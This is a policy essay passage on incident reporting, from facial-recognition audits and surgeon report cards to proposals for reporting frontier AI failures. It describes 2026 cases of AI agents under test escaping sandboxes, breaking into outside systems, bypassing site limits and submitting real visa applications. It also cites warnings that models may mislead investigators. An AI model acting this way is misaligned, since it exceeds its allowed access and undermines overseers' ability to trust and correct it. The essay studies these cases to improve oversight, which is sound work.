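| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
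| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 points |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 points |

All three named companies released new versions within about seven months, and IBM and Microsoft referred to the audit when they did. That is good evidence that the audit influenced them. The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker than it looks. Nobody had tested their products in 2017, so they might have improved just as much from a worse start.

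The second test also shows why outsiders should check a company's account of its own repairs. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5 per cent for darker-skinned women, but Raji and Buolamwini measured 17 per cent. IBM had counted only the answers with a confidence score of at least 99 per cent.

Later work narrowed the result. *Saving Face* (2020) found that Amazon's and Microsoft's gaps were smallest in gender classification, the task on which researchers had publicly audited both companies, and concluded that an audit may lead companies to fix only what it tests. Face matching is a different task, and in 2019 NIST still found large racial differences in false matches.

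In June 2020, amid protests over racial injustice in the United States, IBM left the facial recognition market, Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to police until a federal law regulated the technology. The protests were the immediate cause. The audits had given campaigners and legislators evidence to cite, but it is impossible to tell how much that evidence contributed.

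Twitter is another example without a comparison group. Outside researchers and the company's own staff found that its software for cropping pictures favoured white faces, and Twitter stopped using it for most previews, according to *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025). Twitter could easily show the whole picture instead, but a police force or hospital that finds bias in its software may not have such an easy alternative.

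### Surgeons who avoided the sickest patients

New York began publishing the death rates of heart bypass patients at each hospital in December 1990, and later those of each surgeon. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which the death rate, adjusted for how ill the patients were, fell from 4.17 per cent in 1989 to 2.45 per cent in 1992.

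Surgeons can lower their published death rates by choosing their patients. Suppose a surgeon operates on 90 patients with a 2 per cent risk of death and ten with a 20 per cent risk. On average, 3.8 of the 100 will die. If the surgeon turns away the ten sickest, the published death rate falls to 2 per cent. If half of those ten then die without the operation, average deaths among the original 100 rise to 6.8.

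Risk adjustment is meant to prevent this, but a surgeon can see signs of frailty that the statistics leave out. In one survey, 63 per cent of heart surgeons said that the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) mentions this survey and compares elderly patients in New York and Pennsylvania, which both published surgical death rates, with patients in other states from 1987 to 1994.

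Dranove and colleagues followed everyone who went to hospital with a heart attack, including people who never had surgery. Bypass operations became more common, but only among healthier patients. Sicker patients were no more likely to get one, and their chance of returning to hospital with heart failure within a year rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 9.4 per cent. One benefit was that more of the severely ill went to teaching hospitals, which may have been better equipped to treat them. The researchers concluded that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run. Among only the patients who had bypass surgery, the death rate fell, as earlier studies had reported.

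In 2006 New York began excluding some of the riskiest patients from its published death rates for a procedure that reopens blocked arteries. These were patients whose heart attack had left the heart unable to pump enough blood. NEJM Journal Watch describes a study of 45,977 such patients in New York and four comparison states. Healio's *Change in public reporting standards may lead to greater use of PCI* (2016) reports that after the change, these patients became 28 per cent more likely to have the procedure in New York and 9 per cent more likely elsewhere. New York's relative increase was therefore about 17 per cent (1.28 ÷ 1.09), although its doctors still used the procedure less often than those in the other states. Some New York doctors had apparently been withholding the procedure because a death would worsen the published rates.

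Not every study finds this. *Effect of public reporting of surgeons' outcomes on patient selection* (Vallance, Fearnhead and colleagues, 2018) examined 111,431 bowel cancer patients in England before and after individual surgeons' results were published. According to the Royal College of Surgeons' *Response to The BMJ paper on public reporting of individual surgeons outcomes* (2018), the study found no evidence that surgeons avoided risky patients or manipulated data, and it found a substantial fall in deaths after planned operations. The study compared two periods rather than two groups, so other improvements in care could explain the fall. *Public reporting of PCI operator outcomes* (Kelham, Wragg and Jones, 2019) reports that reviews of the wider research find mostly positive effects on patients, but with large differences between studies.

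AI developers could respond to published incident counts much as the New York surgeons did. Tests that give a powerful model difficult tasks and real tools are the most likely to end in an incident. A developer could reduce its count by running fewer of them, but it would then learn less about what the model can do before releasing it. Avoidance isn't always bad, though. Detroit police now make very few face searches, and some New York employers have stopped using hiring software. Whether that is a loss depends on how useful and accurate the tool was, and the benefit of a face search is much less clear than that of a heart operation.

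### What the cases with a traceable change have in common

The disclosures with the clearest effects named an organisation and described a particular failure. Waymo's reports described cars hitting gates, OSHA's press releases described violations at one workplace, and Williams's lawsuit described one arrest. Detroit's weekly counts and Massachusetts's yearly tables did not describe any failures.

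The information also reached someone with a reason to use it and the means to do so. California's motor vehicle regulator could suspend Cruise's permits, and a federal court can enforce Detroit's settlement. Investors could sell their shares in a mining company. Anthropic had no power over OpenAI, but it could search its own test records. The Massachusetts Senate could act on the face search figures, but they showed no obvious problem for it to solve.

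Reports were also more likely to change conduct if the organisation could fix the problem and others could check the repair. Waymo could change its software, and further collisions with gates would have appeared in later reports. Raji and Buolamwini could run the same photographs through the new versions of the facial-analysis software. New York's hiring law provides no such check, because an employer's next audit may use different data.

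London doesn't fit this pattern well. The Met raised its threshold although no outside body had to respond to its counts. If the Met acted out of concern about the counts, publication can change conduct without such a requirement. If it was responding to Shaun Thompson's case, the change resembles Detroit's. With so few cases, the pattern could change depending on which explanation is right.

The severity of the failures is a rival explanation. A woman trapped under a driverless car, a father arrested in front of his children and an AI break-in at another company would have attracted attention under almost any rules. The cases with dramatic harm also produced the lawsuits, press coverage and detailed records, so the effects of severity and disclosure are hard to separate.

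Successful deterrence would be almost impossible to observe by comparison. A police force that took more care because it had to report its mistakes might make none, leaving journalists nothing to write about. The mining and workplace studies could detect such effects because injuries gave them a separate measure of safety at hundreds of sites. For most AI errors, the only count comes from the organisations whose conduct is in question.

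## What an effective reporting regime for frontier AI failures would require

California officials decided that the Hugging Face breach fell outside their reporting law, and researchers have proposed several ways to close the gap. The fullest list is in GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from an AI governance think tank. It recommends that policymakers:

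1. extend compulsory reporting to near misses
2. include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses
4. require more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever is running it
5. specify what data developers must preserve
6. try out safe harbours that encourage early, candid reports
7. make developers plan fixes, check that they carry them out and ensure that the whole industry learns the lessons

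The brief adds that OpenAI notified EU authorities of the breach. But EU rules don't require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn, so a company can comply fully while its competitors keep making the same mistake.

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compared reporting systems in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They found that a system rarely aims both to learn from failures and to hold companies responsible for them, because people who expect a fine are less candid. They suggest running a separate system for each purpose. GovAI's list serves both purposes, and much of the disagreement over reporting stems from the conflict between them.

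### Which events to report

A threshold based on harm has the advantage that deaths and large losses are hard to dispute and rare enough for a small office to read every report. But Arnold and Llerena point out that a government would hear about a mass-casualty event anyway. They would require reports of model theft and loss of control even when nobody is hurt. They also suggest covering events that are unexpected, show advanced AI abilities in fields such as biology and hacking, or expose a failure of safety or security.

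GovAI would also make it compulsory to report near misses. These are far more common than harmful events, so reports of them can show which safeguards keep failing before one fails badly. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82 per cent of reported safety incidents did no harm and less than 1 per cent did major harm. They also cite an estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events.

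The same figures support the objection that regulators would receive too many trivial reports to handle. California says OpenAI lost control of its agents over 80 times. If each loss of control came with 300 near misses, one developer would have 24,000 near misses to report. An official who spent two hours on each would need 48,000 hours, or about 27 years of full-time work. The ratio comes from medicine and is the top of the range, but even a tenth as many reports would be too many to read with care.

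Sorting the events would solve most of this problem. A developer could file an individual report whenever an agent reached an outside system without permission, copied model weights or interfered with monitoring. It could list the other events in a quarterly table showing which safeguard failed and what stopped the agent. A new kind of near miss would still need its own report, because the table would have no row for it. The regulator would also have to set the severity scale, since the federal guidance of October 2026 leaves each organisation to write its own.

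With so few frontier developers, it seems safer to require near-miss reports than to rely on voluntary ones, and to penalise only a failure to file. Wei and Heim found that most industries collect these reports voluntarily, and that researchers agree nobody should be punished for making one. Aviation's confidential system has received more than two million reports since 1975, but when the US railway regulator copied it, only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to join, because they compete fiercely and already share little technical information. Aviation's main incentive, that pilots who report a mistake may avoid a penalty, also works poorly for AI, because engineers have no licence to protect and their employers hold the logs.

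Proposals also differ on when the duty to report should begin. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would cover only incidents after deployment. It treats frontier AI as a "security-critical" sector, like civil nuclear power and aviation, and aims to counter threats to national security. Starting at deployment would leave developers freer to experiment, but it would not have covered the Hugging Face breach, which happened during testing. Arnold and Llerena expect developers to keep using their most capable models internally first, often with fewer safeguards. GovAI's approach, which includes training, testing and internal use, fits the evidence from 2026 much better.

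Companies will look for loopholes in the definition, however broad it is. Wei and Heim describe research by Kesari (2023) on American laws that require companies to report data breaches. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report thefts even when the thief had also taken the key. States that closed this loophole saw 13.1 per cent fewer consumer complaints about data breaches. Arnold and Llerena would let an agency refine the definition by regulation, within narrow limits. The agency could then close such loopholes quickly and drop events that have become too well understood to be worth reporting.

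### Who should have to report

A reporting duty on developers alone misses much of what happens after a model is released. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its developer may never see it fail. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) gives an example from June 2026, when University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads between devices. The model's developer would have no record of such an attack.

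Matias and Zhang criticise laws that use training compute to decide who is covered. They would instead base coverage on how autonomously a system acts, where people use it and which tools it has, and they would spread the reporting duty along the supply chain. By early 2026 people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools, and half of the downloaded agents were designed to work in unconstrained environments.

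A computing threshold is easier to enforce than a test of autonomy, though those who prefer the autonomy test are right about where the risk is going. Training above the threshold is expensive and hard to hide, so officials can work out which companies are covered. If every business had to judge how autonomous its software was, many would decide that the law did not apply to them, as New York employers did with the law on hiring software.

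A regulator could avoid that problem by naming the frontier developers, as the road safety regulator names carmakers, and giving deployers a narrower duty triggered by specific events. Any organisation whose agent entered someone else's system without permission, or sent false information to a public body, would have to report the event, whichever model the agent used. Nobody would have to classify their software in advance. The rule would do little about criminals who run open models, and the state would depend on victims to report those cases.

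Victims and users often don't know whom to tell. In a European Commission survey cited by Wei and Heim, 81 per cent of consumers with a faulty product had told the shop or service provider, 26 per cent the manufacturer and 10 per cent a government agency. Deployers should therefore have to pass reports of serious failures on to the developer. NIST, NSA and CISA also ask organisations that train or test agents to set up channels for outsiders to report incidents. But victims can't report an AI failure if they don't recognise it as one. Philadelphia police had marked the false homicide tip as spam, so they had no reason to ask whether an AI had written it.

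Several imperfect sources can together provide good coverage. Wei and Heim cite a study which estimated that 91 per cent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft were reported to the US aviation regulator. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7 per cent of reports and added details to another 7 per cent. A bird strike is easier to notice than an intrusion by an AI agent, so AI incident reporting may never be as complete.

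Employees may be the best source on events a company knows about but has not disclosed. Fear of being identified is one of the main reasons employees keep quiet, according to Wei and Heim, but fully anonymous reports are hard to follow up. A channel in which only the recipient knows the employee's name would let an investigator ask questions without exposing the employee to the company.

### A quick notice and a full report

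The White House wants to hear about incidents at once. The Super Intelligence Force said in a statement that "delayed notification" would not be tolerated, but named no penalty (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). Arnold and Llerena think that only a small share of incidents need such speed and that a rushed report can distract the people trying to stop the agent. For urgent incidents, they propose a simple notice followed by a thorough report once the event is over. Wei and Heim also suggest phased reports for severe incidents.

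The notice should take a few minutes to write. It should include the names of the developer and the model, what seems to have happened, who may be affected and whether it is still going on. New York's 72-hour deadline would be long enough, but the clock should start when the developer has reasonable grounds to suspect an incident, not when it has determined that one occurred. Some suspicions will turn out to be wrong, so the developer should be able to withdraw a notice without penalty.

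For the full report, the questions that Arnold and Llerena ask about the Hugging Face breach would make a good template. They want to know:

- how hard it was to escape from the test environment
- what instructions and incentives the agents had
- how their safeguards differed from those of the public models
- how the developer found the breach and how hard it was to stop
- whether similar events had given earlier warning
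- what protection will be in place when testing restarts

Without these answers, very different failures look the same. OpenAI's agents escaped by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. Anthropic's models used an internet connection that a configuration mistake had left open, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). We learn more from the first case about what agents can do, and more from the second about how carefully people set up the test. California's "short and plain statement" could describe either case as an agent reaching the internet.

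A common form would also reduce paperwork. Wei and Heim count at least 45 federal requirements to report cybersecurity incidents, which are run by 22 agencies and sometimes duplicate one another. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center works better for environmental and transport accidents, taking a single report and forwarding it to the right agency. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) called for a coordinated American approach before the first state laws passed, and Wei and Heim credit it with the idea of one reporting standard for government, industry and non-profits. California, New York and Illinois already share a definition of a critical safety incident, so they could start by sharing a form.

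### Preserving logs and tracing agents

The quality of a full report depends on the developer's records. Wei and Heim cite evidence that companies sometimes keep fewer records when they fear a court will see them, which is a strong reason for the law to specify which records developers must keep. GovAI recommends this, and according to Hoefer, the federal guidance calls for tamper-resistant logs and a reconstruction of what the agents did.

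A year would be a sensible minimum for keeping logs of any test in which an agent can use real tools. Anthropic found its January intrusion in August, so a company that deleted its test logs after six months might have lost the evidence. Storing logs of customers' conversations for a year would raise serious privacy problems, but limiting this requirement to testing and internal use would avoid most of them.

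The logs must also be out of the agent's reach. Matias and Zhang warn that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at its tasks, gives models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that scientists have no reliable remedy. Investigators should therefore not rely on a model's own account of why it acted, and should be careful about using that model to search the records.

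Tracing an agent is a separate problem. Hugging Face knew that an autonomous agent had attacked it, but the public didn't learn whose agent it was until five days later. The federal guidance recommends sending agents' network traffic through a monitored gateway. If developers kept records of that traffic, a victim could give them the time and address of an attack and ask whether the agent was theirs. Agents could also carry identifiers, although one that has already broken out of its environment may no longer carry its identifier. Neither method would trace a copy of an open model running on a stranger's computer.

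### Confidentiality and safe harbour

A candid report may set out what failed, what engineers knew and when they knew it. Hoefer notes that this information is as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as it is to someone trying to prevent the next incident. Companies may therefore object that a reporting law makes them incriminate themselves. In the United States, the constitutional right against self-incrimination covers people but not companies, so the objection is stronger for individual employees. In practice, though, a company's lawyers will remove anything from its report that could be used against it.

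*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes protecting developers from legal liability arising from their participation in a reporting scheme. It also suggests that developers pay a deposit up front and get it back gradually if they report in good faith. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72 per cent of doctors said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from use in lawsuits. The survey covers only what doctors said they would do, so GovAI is wise to recommend a trial before the protection is made permanent.

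A broad safe harbour could leave victims without a remedy. If a developer's agent destroys a hospital's records, an early report should not cancel the hospital's claim. The law could instead bar plaintiffs from using the developer's analysis of its own mistakes as evidence, while still letting them obtain the logs and question witnesses. A late or false report would lose this protection, so the rule would not have helped Cruise, which left the worst part of a crash out of its reports.

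### Who should investigate

Companies have so far chosen who investigates their failures. METR is examining Anthropic's incidents under an agreement with the company. Irregular, whose test environment was involved in the first three incidents, told Axios it was conducting its own investigation. GovAI finds that the voluntary investigations of 2026 produced concrete lessons but left important questions open because their scope was limited.

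The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, could be a model for an AI investigation body. It cannot punish anyone, and it lets the companies involved and outside experts take part in its investigations. Wei and Heim say this makes companies more willing to cooperate, because they get access to the findings. An AI body could investigate when an agent harms an outsider, or when a near miss reveals a serious new kind of failure. It would need the power to demand logs, since OpenAI allegedly gave California's attorney general mainly public material and redacted messages.

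Finding independent investigators would be harder than writing the law. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* lists 18 writers and advisers. Since finishing their work on it, one has joined Anthropic, one OpenAI, and one the California office that receives incident reports. These moves are not improper, but they show how small the pool of experts is and support Matias and Zhang's call for strong conflict-of-interest rules.

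The Carnegie report describes California's law as a way of trusting companies to manage risks while empowering the government to verify their claims. But *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The events of 2026 support ARI's argument, since California learned of OpenAI's 80 incidents through an investigation that it had to begin on other grounds.

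### What to publish

Developers object that publishing incidents would reveal trade secrets and help attackers. Both risks are real, but a short public summary can usually omit the details that create them. For example, it was safe to disclose that OpenAI's agents had escaped through an unknown flaw, and this was enough to make Anthropic search its own records. Describing the flaw before the software's makers had fixed it would have put other users in danger.

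A rule could let developers withhold a specific method until a fix is available, and genuine trade secrets for longer. They would have to tell the regulator what they removed and why. The summary should appear on time with only the disputed passages missing, unlike the description in a US crash report.

Arnold and Llerena accept that confidentiality matters, but they note that outside experts, including employees of OpenAI's competitors, asked many of the best questions about the Hugging Face breach. They also suggest that laws could let companies anonymise and combine their reports. This makes sense for near misses, but for serious incidents it would remove the facts that other companies need. It would also hide the developer's name, and being named puts pressure on a developer to act.

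Sharing lessons privately among developers is a weaker alternative to mandatory disclosure. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, describes an agreement between developers including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. It is unclear how much the developers use this agreement. An agent that quietly fills in the wrong form does not fit easily into any of those categories. Universities, smaller developers and victims also do not see the information exchanged.

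### Checking for missing reports

Regulators need some way to find incidents that developers missed or kept to themselves. Reading a random sample of logs sounds rigorous but works badly for rare events. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs and found three intrusions. If an auditor had read 10,000 of those runs at random, the chance of finding at least one of the three would have been

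1 − (1 − 10,000/141,006)³ = about 20 per cent.

Planted incidents would be more informative because they would show what share of incidents a developer detects. An outside evaluator could stage 50 AI break-outs in a safe copy of the developer's systems without telling the monitoring team. If the team caught 40, its detection rate for events of that kind would be about 80 per cent. The detection rate for real incidents could be lower, since they may be stranger than staged ones. British police can test their face-scanning cameras in much the same way.

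A regulator could also require every named developer to search its logs whenever one developer finds a new kind of failure. Anthropic began its review voluntarily because of OpenAI's disclosure. A compulsory version would give each developer, say, 30 days to search and reply, even if it found nothing. Failing to reply would then be a breach, which it was not for Virginia's police departments. Giving outsiders access to records can help even before they read them. Anthropic found its fourth incident after gathering records to share with METR.

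### Penalties and the incentive to test

A fine for hiding an incident works only if the company thinks it might be caught. Suppose that reporting an incident would cost a developer $10 million in lawsuits and lost business. If it stays silent, there is a 20 per cent chance that the incident comes out anyway, and it then pays the $10 million plus a fine, F. On money alone, reporting is cheaper only if

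$10 million < 0.2 × ($10 million + F),

so the fine would have to exceed $40 million. Better detection or a safe harbour changes the answer a great deal.

| Chance that a hidden incident comes out | Cost of reporting it | Fine needed to make reporting cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $10 million | More than $40 million |
| 50% | $10 million | More than $10 million |
| 20% | $2 million, with a safe harbour | Any fine |

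The amounts are invented. At these amounts, California's maximum of $1 million per violation would be enough only in the last row. The EU's maximum, 3 per cent of turnover, exceeds $40 million for a company with turnover above about $1.3 billion. There is some evidence that compulsory reports to an enforcer change conduct. Kesari found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by 10.1 per cent on average.

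A developer can report only the incidents it finds, and a penalty for each one reported would discourage it from looking. This is the most serious objection to requiring developers to report incidents found in tests. Arnold and Llerena reply that the law should set a minimum standard for testing, so that a company cannot avoid reports by skipping or weakening its risk assessments. They also favour periodic reports. METR and others have argued that these reduce the pressure to rush an assessment before a release.

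Penalties should apply to late or false reports, missing logs and inadequate monitoring, not to the number of incidents. Developers should also publish how many test runs they made with real tools and how many they reviewed, so that a developer that found three intrusions in 141,006 reviewed runs would look better than one that found none in 500.

### Making sure that the fix works

GovAI would require a plan to fix each failure and a check that the developer has carried out the plan. Under the federal guidance, developers should verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work. A stricter rule could require the regulator's approval before a restart, but that might delay the safety tests that reveal dangerous behaviour. A reasonable compromise would let the developer restart once it has told the regulator what changed and how it tested the change. Regulators could require approval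 only when an agent has harmed someone or the same failure has happened twice.

The test should cover more than the original mistake. After Anthropic's July disclosure, a good plan would have included checking where else an agent that was supposed to be in a simulation could reach the real internet. That might have prevented the 19 visa applications in August.

### A model report on the visa applications

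The visa applications are a useful test of these ideas because they did little damage and California's law probably did not require a report. The drafts below draw on the accounts by Curi and colleagues and Hoefer and, for the correction, also on Southern (2026), *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. "Unknown" marks details that those accounts leave open, many of which Anthropic could presumably fill in from its own records.

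Anthropic could have sent the first notice in late September, soon after it discovered the applications.

| First notice | Entry |
|---|---|
| Developer | Anthropic |
| Model | Unknown |
| Apparent event | A model under test submitted visa applications through the State Department's public website instead of a practice form |
| Date of event | One application in May 2026 and 19 in August; exact dates unknown |
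| Date of first suspicion | Late September; exact date unknown |
| Affected parties | US State Department; any others unknown |
| Affected parties informed | Not yet |
| Still happening | No |
| Logs preserved | Unknown |

The full report would follow once Anthropic had investigated.

| Full report | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | Complete a practice copy of a government form; exact instructions unknown |
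| Sequence of events | The practice copy failed to load. The model found the real form on a live website and submitted it there |
| Scale | 20 incomplete applications for non-immigrant visas; number of test runs unknown |
| Attempts to hide the action | Unknown |
| Safeguards | The model had live web access; other limits unknown |
| Method of detection | Unknown |
| Reason for missing the May application | Unknown |
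| Harm | The department processed no applications and found no compromise of its systems. Use of real people's details unknown |
| Notification | Anthropic told the State Department on 8 October |
| Cause | The practice form failed while the real one was within reach; why the model treated them as interchangeable is unknown |
| Related events | A false tip to Philadelphia police; models working around website restrictions |
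| Correction | Anthropic cut off live web access for internal evaluations |
| Test of the correction | Unknown |

The public summary could be much shorter:

> In May and August 2026, an AI model that Anthropic was testing sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form. When the form failed to load, it found the real one online and submitted that instead. Anthropic discovered the applications in late September and told the department on 8 October. The department had processed none of them, and its systems were not compromised. Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. It does not yet know why it missed the first application. Other developers should check what their agents do when a practice website fails.

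The summary contains no trade secrets and nothing that would help an attacker. The sentence about the missed application is a placeholder, and it matters most to other developers. If a monitor flagged the May application and nobody read the alert, Anthropic needed more reviewers or fewer false alarms. If no monitor covered tests that involved filling in forms, other companies may well have the same gap.
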